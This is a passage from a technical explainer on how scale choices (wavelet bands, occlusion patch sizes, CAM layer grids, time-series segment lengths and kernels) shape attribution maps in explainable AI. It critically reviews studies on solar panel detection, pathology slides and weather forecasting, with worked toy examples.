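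The product c × d, which was a problem for the coarse-to-fine paths, shows how the index treats joint effects. Suppose separate coin tosses decide whether to keep the coarse structure and the fine detail. The output is 1 if both are kept and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 3/16. The coarse structure alone, the fine detail alone and their joint effect each account for one third of this variance. The coarse structure and the fine detail therefore each have a total index of 2/3, so neither gets all the credit. These scores add up to 4/3 because both include the joint effect. They also have no sign, so a high score may belong to structure that counts against the class.

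The method runs the model N(K + 2) times, where K is the number of cells and N is the number of random designs. With K = 784 and the recommended N = 8, one image requires 6,288 runs. Kasmi and colleagues name this amount of computation as the main limitation.

The WCAM evaluation used 100 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet50, WCAM's μ-Fidelity was 0.191, compared with 0.108 for the same Sobol method applied to pixels. Adding up the scores across scales to get an ordinary pixel map lowered the result to −0.037. The paper attributes the difference to the scale information. As with WAM, however, changing the map also changed the units that the test removes. Insertion scores ranged from 0.150 on VGG16 to 0.737 on EfficientNet.

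Another experiment tested whether a network uses the same scales for all images of a class. The researchers took 50 images from each of 20 classes, added up each image's scores at each scale, and compared the totals. Two images of the same class differed about as much as two random ones. The average profile for a class, such as the Maltese dog or the steel arch bridge, may therefore hide large differences between individual photographs.

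### Why a solar panel detector failed

In aerial photographs, a detail's size in pixels corresponds to its size on the ground. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, details 4 to 8 pixels across measure 0.8 to 1.6 metres. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, used this correspondence to study a ResNet-50 that detects solar panels on roofs. Grid operators would like to use such detectors to map small installations, which often lack central records.

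The researchers trained the detector on Google images reduced to 20 centimetres per pixel, then changed one condition at a time. The F1 score combines the share of panels the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Test images | F1 score | Panels missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as in training | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, outside France | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, 10 cm per pixel | 0.89 | 19% |
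| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | 0.46 | 68% |

Images from IGN, the French public mapping agency, showed the same installations at the same resolution, so the failure came mainly from differences in the cameras, processing and conditions on the day. The images from outside France covered nearby countries, so they provide little evidence about more distant places.

WCAM maps suggested which structure the detector had lost. In one Google image, it relied mainly on the panel's grid pattern, which was clearest at scales of 4 to 8 pixels. The pattern was missing from the IGN image, and the detector no longer recognised the panel. In another case, the detector began to respond to objects beside the panel at scales of 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 pixels. Where the detector still recognised a panel in the IGN image, the same scales remained important.

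These examples are plausible, but the measured link is weak. Kasmi and colleagues correlated the change in WCAM's scale scores between the two images with the change in the predicted probability. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.19), so it could easily be chance. They nevertheless say that WCAM "consistently captures" the change in the model's behaviour. Comparing the images directly gave a stronger correlation. Across 4,321 test images, the prediction changed more when the two versions were less similar in structure larger than 8 pixels (correlation −0.41).

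As a second line of evidence, they tested a simple classifier built on fixed wavelet filters, which uses fine detail of about two pixels. Its F1 score was 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images. They infer that clean fine detail carries over between providers but separates panels from other objects poorly. However, random guessing scores 0.47, so this classifier's score had little room to fall when the provider changed.

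Retraining the detector gives a more direct test. If reliance on the finest detail contributed to the failure, removing that detail from the training images should help:

| Training | F1 on IGN images | Panels missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.44 | 70% | 4% |
| Best standard augmentation | 0.51 | 63% | 6% |
| Blurred images | 0.74 | 2% | 51% |
| Blurred, with random coefficients removed | 0.58 | 53% | 13% |
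| Trained on IGN images | 0.88 | 4% | 18% |

Blurring almost eliminated missed panels, but the detector then raised false alarms on half of the images without panels. Kasmi and colleagues prefer the version that also sets 20% of the coefficients at chosen scales to zero, because its errors are more balanced. They say this version uses no information from the IGN dataset, but they chose the blur by comparing Google and IGN images by eye. The results support a role for fine detail, though the high rate of false alarms suggests that the detector also needed some of that detail.

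The 2025 paper by Kasmi and colleagues adds an example in which the detector missed a panel in a cleaner image. WAM indicated that the detector had relied on noise at the finest scales of the original. A pixel heat map could have marked the panel, but it could not have shown which scales the detector relied on.

### What depends on the wavelet and its grid

The size labels are approximate. Because the scale doubles at every level, structures of 5 and 7 pixels fall in the same band. The ripples also sit on a fixed grid, so a pattern's size label can depend on its position. For example, a gradient of (1, 1, −1, −1) has the Haar coefficients 0, 2, 0 and 0, so it is entirely coarse-scale. If the pattern moves by one pixel and wraps around at the end, it becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1), with coefficients 0, 0, −1.41 and 1.41, which makes it entirely fine-scale even though its shape has not changed.

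Real images will rarely give such an extreme result, but each scale's share of the attribution can still depend on where the grid starts. For gradient methods, an analyst can transform the same gradient on several shifted grids and average the shares without running the model again.

The choice of wavelet also matters. Haar wavelets respond to sharp steps, the smoother Daubechies wavelets to gradual changes and textures, and biorthogonal wavelets to curves and contours. Kasmi and colleagues argue that the importance of a scale at a location does not depend on this choice. For images, they report an insertion score of 0.422 and a deletion score of 0.078 with all three wavelets, identical to eight decimal places. Such exact agreement is surprising because the test uses incomplete sets of coefficients, which generally give different images with different wavelets, whereas a complete set rebuilds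 the same image with any wavelet. Kasmi and colleagues' example maps also look different for Haar and Daubechies wavelets.

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) take their units of attribution from the image instead of a grid. They extract connected bright and dark shapes, label each with one of eight size levels, and estimate its Shapley value. A shape keeps its size label when it moves by a pixel. Prabhakaran et al. stress that changing the units changes the explanation. The same applies to changing the wavelet.

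Removing coefficients, like adding strong noise, can also create images unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph that lacks only its horizontal edges of 2 to 4 pixels in one corner. In another experiment in the WAM paper, masks removed up to 90% of the coefficients while the class score stayed about the same or rose. The paper interprets this as a sign that the decision may depend on a small subset of coefficients, but a higher score could also reflect the model's overconfidence on an unfamiliar image.

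Training the detector on inputs with randomly removed coefficients, as in the solar panel study, partly solves this problem because the training data then includes such gaps. But this training also changes the detector, so its explanations do not apply to the original one.

There appear to be few independent tests of these methods. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) compare their own method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine, with 12 others, including WCAM. They assess localisation, fidelity and the computation required, but not whether WCAM divides importance correctly between scales. Applying WCAM to a model built to use structure of one known size would test this directly.

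## The size of the region that is hidden

Removing wavelet coefficients takes detail of one size out of an image. A simpler method is to hide a whole region and record how far the model's output falls. This works for any model and needs no gradients, but it requires choosing the size of the region, which is the smoothing scale in this section.

### Patches, random masks and superpixels

Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image x and gives each position the score f(x) − f(x̄), where x̄ is the image with the patch in place. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel square that moves 3 pixels at a time has 66 positions in each direction, so one map takes 4,357 runs of the model, including one for the original image.

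RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once with random masks. It enlarges each mask from a coarse grid and shifts it by a random amount, so the size of the grid's cells sets the size of the regions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible, if we ignore the soft edges that the enlargement creates.

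LIME for images divides the picture into superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It greys out random subsets of them, then fits its usual linear model. Superpixels follow edges, so the resulting maps don't look like overlapping squares. The analyst still has to choose the number of superpixels and the kernel width.

### Four pixels, two rankings

A model with four pixels, all equal to 1, shows why the size matters:

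f = 0.4x₁ + 0.6 max(x₃, x₄)

The output is 1. The second pixel has no effect, and x₃ and x₄ are redundant because either one alone contributes the full 0.6. Hiding a pixel sets it to 0.

| Hidden pixels | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 0 |

Hiding one pixel at a time makes x₁ seem to be the only pixel that matters. When the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are hidden in turn, the right-hand pair ranks first. The single-pixel scores leave out the redundant evidence, so they add up to only 0.4, although hiding the whole image lowers the output by 1. The pair scores include all of the evidence, but the left-hand pair's score of 0.4 doesn't show that only x₁ contributes to it.

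A pair of regions is large enough to cover the redundant evidence, but the pair (2, 3) in the last row of the table covers only half of it and scores 0. The position of the regions can therefore matter as much as their size.

In text, the hidden region can likewise be a word or a whole sentence. If a film review praises the acting twice in one sentence, hiding either word of praise alone may hardly affect a classifier's output, but hiding the whole sentence may change its prediction.

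Random masks reduce the problem, because some of them hide both redundant pixels. If each mask keeps each pixel with probability one half, the average output is 0.8 when x₃ is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, a difference of 0.3. The differences for the four pixels are 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which are also their Shapley values. RISE uses only the averages for visible pixels, which are 0.85, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.8. These averages rank the pixels in the same order, but they give x₂ a positive score even though it has no effect on the output.

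This remedy fails when many pixels are redundant. If any one of ten pixels were enough to contribute the 0.6, only one mask in 512 would hide the other nine, and the difference for each pixel would be about 0.001. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often carry the same evidence, which is a good reason to hide them together in large cells.

### How far the maps move in practice

In 2020, when most methods came with settings that their users rarely questioned, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much those settings changed the explanations. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist adversarial changes. They varied one setting at a time:

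- the patch size in occlusion
- the number of superpixels, the number of samples and the random seed in LIME
- the blur radius, the number of steps and the seed in Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that removes the prediction when blurred
- the noise level and the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad

Bansal and colleagues tried patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels on artificial images of a tennis ball against a black background 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the three smallest patches gave blank maps because enough of the ball always remained visible. When it was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. In a real photograph of a white fence, even the 53-pixel patch did not significantly lower the output.

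The table gives the results for the ordinary ResNet-50. Similarity compares the maps' visual structure and is 1 when the maps are identical. Localisation error measures how badly a map outlines the labelled object. The number after ± is the average spread of an image's score as the setting changes.

| Setting varied | Similarity | Insertion score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
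| Patch size, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| LIME's seed | 0.56 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful Perturbation's seed | 0.72 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad copies, 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |

Patch size moved the insertion score more than any other setting in the table. The similarity of 0.82 may make occlusion look more stable than it is, because two nearly blank maps count as similar. Changing the patch by a single pixel hardly altered the map, but the localisation error still varied by about a quarter of its mean. (The paper's text puts this at about 10%, which doesn't match its own table.)

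In LIME, changing the number of superpixels made the insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. But this ratio compares averages over all 1,735 photographs, and averaging largely cancels the seed's effects. If those effects are independent between images, averaging shrinks them about 42-fold. For a single map, the number of superpixels may therefore matter only a few times as much as the seed.

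Across the settings in the table, the three accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. But the maps from occlusion and LIME were not consistently more stable for the adversarially trained networks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this training protects against small changes to pixels but not against the loss of whole regions.

They also found that smoothing can hide a difference between two models. As they raised the number of noisy copies, the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient map of the adversarially trained one. Someone comparing the two maps might conclude that the networks rely on the same pixels.

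Bansal and colleagues propose judging attribution methods by their sensitivity to settings. This makes sense for a random seed, which should not affect the scores, but less sense for patch size. In the four-pixel model, hiding single pixels should give different scores from hiding pairs, and a method that gave the same scores for both would miss something about the model.

### The grid of a deep layer

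Some methods have a region size that nobody chose, because it comes from the network's design. A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, and the later layers describe it on a coarser grid. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records where the layer responds to some pattern. A class activation map is a weighted sum of these channels:

map = ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ)

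Here Aₖ is the grid of channel k, wₖ is the weight of that channel for the class, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM, one of these methods, takes its weights from gradients. Most of these methods use the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most closely related to the classes.

For an image 224 pixels wide, that layer often has a grid of only 7 by 7, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. Software interpolates between the cells, which produces smooth blobs but adds no information. The position of a blob is also approximate, because a unit in a deep layer responds to pixels well outside its own cell.

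*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to check whether a mole's border is irregular. A map that marks only the mole's general area doesn't help with this check. An early layer with a 56 by 56 grid has cells only 4 pixels wide, but it responds mostly to edges and textures, whatever the class, and its maps are noisy.

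*FeatUp* (2024) addresses the coarse grid by training a separate component to enlarge the deep features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224, then computing the class activation map from the enlarged features. The paper reports stronger and more precise explanations. The added detail comes from the trained component, so that detail needs to be checked separately against what the classifier does.

### Combining maps of different scales

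Another approach, *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022), combines maps from several layers. It enlarges the deepest layer's map, multiplies it by the map of the layer before, and repeats until it reaches the resolution of the first layers. Before each multiplication, it divides every value in the finer map by the average of its block, the area covered by one cell of the coarser map. The coarser map therefore determines how much importance each block gets, and the finer map only distributes it within the block.

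A made-up example with two blocks of two pixels shows what this does when the layers highlight different blocks. The coarse map gives higher values to block A, and the fine map gives higher values to block B. The last column shows the average of the two maps after the fine map is scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Pixel | Coarse map | Fine map | Locally normalised product | Plain product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
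| A, left | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| A, right | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.027 | 0.45 |
| B, left | 0.1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| B, right | 0.1 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

With local normalisation, block A scores far higher than block B, although the fine layer responds to A 250 times more weakly. The plain product scores B higher, and the average gives all four pixels intermediate scores. None of the fused maps shows that the layers gave conflicting results. A multiplied map also can't recover evidence that the deepest layer missed, because a score of zero in that layer makes the product zero.

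Englebert and colleagues chose local normalisation because, they argue, the deep layer is the one related to the class and so should determine the importance of an area. They found that the method depends critically on this step. Domeniconi and colleagues apply the same idea in RefineCAM, which uses maps from deep layers to clean up maps from shallow ones. They report that it outperforms existing methods on a measure they designed, which also rewards maps for marking little of the image.

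*CAMERAS* (2021) warns that fusing layers can often make the map worse, so it uses only the last layer. It enlarges the input image to several sizes, computes the layer's activations and gradients at each size, and averages them across sizes before forming the map. Doubling a 224-pixel image turns a 7 by 7 grid into a 14 by 14 one, so each cell covers 16 by 16 original pixels. The method skips any enlargement that changes the prediction. Even when the prediction stays the same, the network may recognise the enlarged object by different details.

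Averaging maps from segmentations of several sizes loses information in a similar way. In the four-pixel model, the single-pixel scores are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The pair scores, split evenly within each pair, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.3, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, which gives credit to the useless x₂ and ranks x₁ first. Hiding x₃ and x₄ together lowers the output by 0.6, while hiding either one alone has no effect, so the two must be redundant. An analyst can notice this only by keeping the maps for different sizes separate.

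### Searching from coarse to fine

Large images make the choice of size harder. A digitised slide of lymph-node tissue can be more than 100,000 pixels wide. On the largest slide that Danese and colleagues used, each cell of a 7 by 7 RISE grid would be nearly 16,000 pixels wide, and occlusion with 224-pixel patches would need about 245,000 runs to cover the slide once. Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine, uses small regions only where large ones have an effect:

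1. It divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid, hides each square in turn and records the change in the output.
2. It splits a square into quarters if its change is more than 25% of the largest change at that level.
3. It hides each quarter and repeats the process until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or it has used up its allowance of runs.
4. It hides random parts of a 16 by 16 grid with 127 masks and fits a regression to rank the areas that the search did not resolve.

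The regression has to estimate 256 effects from 127 masks, so it uses a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. It describes the effects both as single squares and as Haar patterns, which can represent a large uniform area with few coefficients. For images no larger than the model's normal input, the method skips the search and uses 1,023 masks.

If the search splits at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, it needs no more than 17 + 4kℓ runs. An image 8,192 pixels wide has eight levels. With one square split at each level, the search takes 49 runs and the whole method takes 176. Occlusion with 8-pixel patches would take more than a million. When the evidence is spread over many places, k is larger and the search takes more runs.

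The replacement for a hidden region also has a scale. The method fills the region with the average colours of a 16 by 16 grid over the whole image, so hiding removes detail but leaves the broad colours in place. On photographs of industrial defects, the average search took 98 runs with this fill and 143 with plain grey, because grey also removes colour and makes more squares look important. But because the fill keeps the average colours, the method can't detect a model's reliance on them.

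The main test used a classifier that detects tumours in slides. Here, AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) measures how well the map separates tumour patches from their surroundings. The next column gives the share of slides on which the highest-ranked patch was at least half tumour. h-Shap also splits regions into quarters, but computes Shapley values for them.

| Method | AUROC | Top patch in tumour | Median runs | Median seconds |
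|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.624 | 12% | 50 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.784 | 18% | 4,096 | 4.73 |
| LIME | 0.815 | 19% | 1,000 | 1.83 |
| h-Shap | 0.917 | 2% | 24,151 | 21.91 |
| Wavelet Find-and-Refine | 0.949 | 89% | 178 | 1.06 |

The other methods covered 45 slides, but h-Shap finished only 31 of them within its limit of 40,000 runs.

All the times in this table rely on image features that the researchers had computed and stored in advance. Their main results table gives 6.3 seconds for Wavelet Find-and-Refine and a projected 38,691 seconds for RISE on one slide, a ratio of about 6,000. Most of that gap arises because Wavelet Find-and-Refine used the stored features and RISE did not. Without stored features, Wavelet Find-and-Refine is still faster, but by much less. It takes a median of 16 minutes per slide, compared with 17 minutes for RISE with 256 masks and 4.4 hours with 4,096.

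Methods with access to the model's internals did better still. On the slides, Grad-CAM located tumours more accurately and had a better deletion score. For a second slide classifier, the model's own attention weights, which it uses to combine evidence from different patches, reached an AUROC of 0.995 in a single run, compared with 0.939 for the search. On slides, the search also stops at 224-pixel squares, the size of the patches the classifier takes as input, so the map can't show where the evidence lies within a patch.

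### What a coarse first pass can miss

A coarse search can detect small evidence. If a large square contains a tiny but decisive detail, hiding the square lowers the output as much as hiding the detail alone would. Danese and colleagues tested this with artificial scenes in which a network had to detect a checkerboard between 16 and 256 pixels wide. In a scene 8,192 pixels wide, the first squares are 2,048 pixels wide, and a 16-pixel checkerboard fills about one part in 16,000 of one. The highest point of the map fell on the target in at least 99.5% of scenes at every image size. For methods whose regions grow with the image, the figure was at most 7% at the largest size.

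These scenes were favourable, though. The researchers kept a scene only if the network answered correctly both with and without the target and its output differed clearly between the two, so removing the target was certain to affect the output.

A search that hides large regions and then splits them can underrate redundant evidence. In the four-pixel model, suppose the search starts with pairs and then splits them into single pixels. Hiding x₃ and x₄ together changes the output most, by 0.6, but hiding either one alone changes nothing. The method's formula gives the result for a large region much less weight than the result for a small one, so x₁ scores 0.45 and x₃ and x₄ only 0.075 each, although that pair affects the output more. If x₃ and x₄ were in different starting pairs, neither would add to the drop in output from hiding its own pair, so they would not lead the search to split either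 pair.

Danese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show it with a model that needs only one copy of a target. The search found one of two copies in one scene and one of four in another. Other methods that hide regions have the same weakness. In scenes with two or four copies, occlusion, RISE, h-Shap and Wavelet Find-and-Refine each found between 29% and 70% of the copies.

The 25% threshold can also exclude weaker evidence. If the most important square changes the output by 1.0, the search will not split a square that changes it by 0.2, even if that square contains a real lesion. The final regression can still rank the area highly, but only on its 16 by 16 grid, whose cells are 512 pixels wide in an image 8,192 pixels wide. Lowering the threshold to 10% used more runs without improving the deletion score. The search could also miss a square that contains evidence both for and against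 the class, if the two effects cancel when they are hidden together.

Results on slides from five other hospitals suggest somewhat worse performance on small tumours. The AUROC was 0.980 on the 16 slides whose largest tumour was more than 2 millimetres across, and 0.918 on the 18 slides where it was 0.2 to 2 millimetres. On 41 slides with several separate tumours, the top 5% of patches touched 52% of the tumours on average, compared with 39% for the best of the other methods that hide regions. Some of the missed tumours may be redundant evidence, because a classifier that only has to decide whether a slide contains cancer can do so from a single tumour.

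## Time windows and forecast lead times

Explanation methods for time series can hide or alter a segment of the input, and the segment's length matters much as patch size does for images. Papers sometimes call this length a horizon. They also use "horizon" for the width of a kernel that spreads a feature's influence over neighbouring output times, and for the lead time of a forecast.

Segment length and kernel width affect only the explanation, but changing the lead time changes which forecast is being explained. A model that predicts the temperature for each of the next ten hours has ten outputs, and the same input can affect each of them differently. The maps for one hour ahead and ten hours ahead can therefore differ completely and both be correct.

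### A slow part and a fast part

Suppose a series is the sum of a slow part, which keeps 0.95 of its value at each step, and a fast part, which keeps 0.5. Both also receive random shocks that nobody can predict. A model that knows the current value of each part makes its best forecast for h steps ahead by computing

0.95^h × slow part + 0.5^h × fast part

The two multipliers are the forecast's sensitivities to the two parts:

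| Steps ahead | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.001 |

One step ahead, the forecast is about twice as sensitive to the slow part as to the fast part. Ten steps ahead, the ratio is about 600. The long forecast does depend almost entirely on the slow part, because little of the fast part's current value remains by then.

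The explanation involves no smoothing. The forecast is linear, so SmoothGrad would return the same scores at every noise level. A longer diffusion time removes fast variation first, as the decay in this table does, but an analyst chooses the diffusion time, while the decay comes from the forecast itself.

### The length of the altered segment

For a time series, Integrated Gradients usually starts from a baseline of zero and scales all the readings up together. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that the readings stay in the same proportions along the whole path, so the method never measures how the model's output changes when a temporal pattern breaks. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

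TIMING uses random segments to divide the series into stretches that keep their real values and stretches that rise from zero along the path. It draws a new division at each step of the path and averages each reading's score over the divisions in which that reading rises. By default, it draws 50 segments, each 10 to 48 time steps long.

A model that multiplies two readings, both equal to 1, shows why segment length matters. If both readings rise from zero together, each gets a score of 0.5. If one keeps its real value while the other rises, the rising one gets 1. When the two situations are equally common, each reading's score averages 0.75. With longer segments, neighbouring readings rise together more often, which moves their scores towards 0.5 even though the model and its output stay the same. The two averages of 0.75 add up to 1.5, but the output changes by 1, so TIMING loses the completeness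 of Integrated Gradients, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested the method mainly on classifiers that read a whole series, such as a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, so lead time plays no role. Their score removes 50 readings one at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the changes in the predicted probabilities. Higher is better. With removed readings set to zero, the results for intensive care were:

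| What keeps its real value | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Integrated Gradients) | 0.342 |
| Random single readings, best setting | 0.354 |
| Stretches set by 50 segments of 10 steps | 0.355 |
| Stretches set by 100 segments of 10 steps | 0.358 |
| Stretches set by 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps | 0.366 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the advantage of longer segments is small for this dataset. Longer segments also cover more of the series, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of coverage. On other datasets, TIMING's gain over Integrated Gradients ranged from 1% for freezer data to 110% for boiler data. These results measure how well each setting finds influential readings, but not how much the map changes with segment length.

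The model's own time resolution can also determine the window length. In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) study networks that find an action in a video and predict when it starts and ends. To explain a predicted boundary, they restore hidden moments in groups of neighbours, taking the groups in random order, because neighbouring moments, like neighbouring pixels, often carry the same evidence. The group size matches the spacing of the points from which the network makes its predictions, and this spacing doubles from each level of the network to the next.

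Lan and colleagues treat the start time, the end time and the action's class as separate outputs. They found that changes in the class score did not reliably track shifts in the predicted boundaries. An explanation of why a network detected a dive may therefore give little information about why it placed the end of the dive at a particular second.

### Smoothing over output times

When a model forecasts a whole day, each feature has a separate influence score for every output time. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* combines these scores with a kernel K. A feature's smoothed influence score at time t is the sum, over all output times s, of K(t, s) times its influence score at s.

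Suppose a feature raises the forecast for 10:00 by 1 and affects no other hour. The kernel determines what the explanation reports:

| Kernel | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no smoothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric, exp(−distance/2) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Causal, same decay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Smoothing with the symmetric kernel gives an influence of 0.37 at 8:00, even though changing the feature would not change the 8:00 forecast. For Shapley values and other scores that are linear in the output, smoothing the scores gives the same result as explaining a weighted sum of the forecasts. A label such as "influence at 8:00" is therefore misleading unless the kernel appears beside it.

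The paper recommends choosing the kernel to suit the question rather than tuning it like an ordinary setting. An unsmoothed score shows which feature drives the output at one instant. In a hypothetical intensive-care case, a symmetric kernel spreads the effect of a shock at hour 10 over the surrounding hours, which suits a doctor asking about a phase of the illness. One kernel may not suit every feature. A kernel that repeats daily captures a drug taken every morning, but it also makes a single event appear to recur daily.

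Researchers trained a random forest on 560 trading days to predict the volatility of a fund that tracks the US stock market. It predicted volatility in 78 five-minute steps from six features known before the market opened. On 13 July 2022, the Federal Reserve published an economic report at 14:00. With a causal kernel, the influence of the feature that marks scheduled announcements began at 14:00 and then faded. The researchers chose this kernel knowing the release time, and the kernel itself produces the fading. The spike at 14:00 is better supported because it also appears without smoothing.

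Their study of electricity demand also needs careful interpretation. It measured how much each feature contributes to the variance of the forecasts for Great Britain. Without smoothing, the contributions varied over the day. Smoothing with a kernel based on the correlations between output times made them almost constant, and the paper concludes that reserves should follow daily planning instead of hourly adjustments.

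Some of this flattening would occur with any strongly correlated outputs. Suppose a feature's effects at two times are perfectly correlated and one is twice as large as the other, so their variances have a ratio of 4 to 1. If the kernel gives all pairs of times equal weight, it sums each time's covariances with every time of day, and the ratio falls to 2 to 1. The flat curve therefore partly reflects the kernel, although the strong correlation across the day is a finding about demand.

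Smoothing doesn't always change the overall ranking of the features. The paper proves that if one feature's influence on a prediction is at least as large as another's at every output time, smoothing with any kernel without negative weights preserves their order in the daily total. This result doesn't cover contributions to variance or to prediction error.

### Following a weather forecast back to its input

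Weather models often produce long forecasts by rollout, feeding each forecast back in as the input for the next step. An explanation can trace the gradient back through all the steps to the original observations and map their influence on the forecast. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) provides a viewer for these maps and software that computes them for Aurora, a large weather model. The viewer plays the maps for successive lead times as frames, each showing how the same initial weather influences the forecast for a different time.

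One example used Integrated Gradients to explain forecasts of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level over Zurich. The forecasts started from the weather at noon UTC on 15 July 2024. In the first frame, temperatures southeast of Zurich had positive scores and a region near Lyon had negative scores. In later frames these patches weakened, and stronger scores appeared over western France and northern Spain, where the wind was blowing towards Zurich.

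We would expect this if the model has learned that air moves. At 15 metres per second, air covers about 320 kilometres in six hours and 650 in twelve, so a longer-range forecast should depend on weather further upstream. The important weather need not be in the same place in every frame, since that place should move.

The evidence that Aurora uses the upstream air in this way is limited. A second method, RISE, marked similar regions in the first frame, but Koprolin and colleagues do not report this comparison for later frames. In most cases, the scores added up to within about 1% of the change in output, and randomising the model's weights removed the structure from the maps. The researchers call these necessary sanity checks. A more direct test would be to change the input humidity over northern Spain and see whether the later forecasts for Zurich respond more than the early ones.

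### Averaging maps that have moved

Noise creates a particular problem for maps of moving weather. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that adding noise to the input can move the bright spots in a gradient map as well as change their strength. One reason is that max pooling sends the gradient back to the largest value in each block, so the gradient moves when noise makes a neighbouring value the largest.

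SmoothGrad averages the maps point by point, so it blurs spots that move from one map to another. If two noisy copies of the input give the maps (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), which has two weak spots. With many copies, the spots merge into a wide smear.

WassersteinGrad treats each map as a pile of sand and measures the difference between two maps by adding up the squared distance each grain must travel to turn one pile into the other. It then finds the barycentre, the map with the smallest total difference from all the noisy maps. For the two maps above, the barycentre is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), a single sharp spot in the middle.

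The barycentre is a sensible summary if both maps show the same spot in slightly different places. If the output depends on two separate places, the barycentre can put all the importance on a place between them that has no influence. The point-by-point average avoids this problem and, unlike the barycentre, estimates the exact gradient of the smoothed model. The barycentre also discards the signs and overall sizes of the gradients, because the maps it combines can't be negative and must have equal mass. A second version multiplies the barycentre by the original gradient to restore the signs.

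Essafouri and colleagues tested both versions on a model that forecasts weather over France one hour at a time, on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. They explained forecast rain around Paris by the west–east wind high in the atmosphere, using 20 noisy copies for each map. As they increased the noise, the highest point of the gradient map moved by up to about 32 kilometres for forecasts one hour ahead and 115 kilometres for five hours ahead, while the model's prediction error rose by less than 1.5%.

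The map's brightest point can exaggerate the movement, because it jumps whenever noise makes a distant spot slightly brighter than the current one. The map's centre of mass moved much less, by 10 to 15 kilometres on average at noise levels that barely affected the forecast.

The faithfulness score in this study masks between 1% and 15% of the grid points, starting with the most important. It measures how often this changes the forecast more than masking random points does. The results for 100 events with heavy rain, five hours ahead, were:

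| Method | Faithfulness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| WassersteinGrad, barycentre | 0.762 | 0.016 |
| WassersteinGrad, with signs restored | 0.760 | 0.017 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.757 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.739 | 0.018 |

The barycentre's lead over SmoothGrad is much smaller than the standard error. At one hour ahead, Essafouri and colleagues report that the barycentre again scored highest, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both scored about 0.81. The barycentre has a clearer advantage in stability, because when they added noise to the input, the pattern of its map changed about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's at one hour ahead. A stable map may be easier to use, but it can still mark the wrong places.

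WassersteinGrad also has a smoothing scale, λ, which sets the strength of a term that favours spread-out transport and makes the calculation feasible. On 25 events, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered an index of the map's concentration from 0.320 to 0.201. Faithfulness hardly changed, from 0.851 to 0.848, so this test gives no reason to prefer the sharper map.

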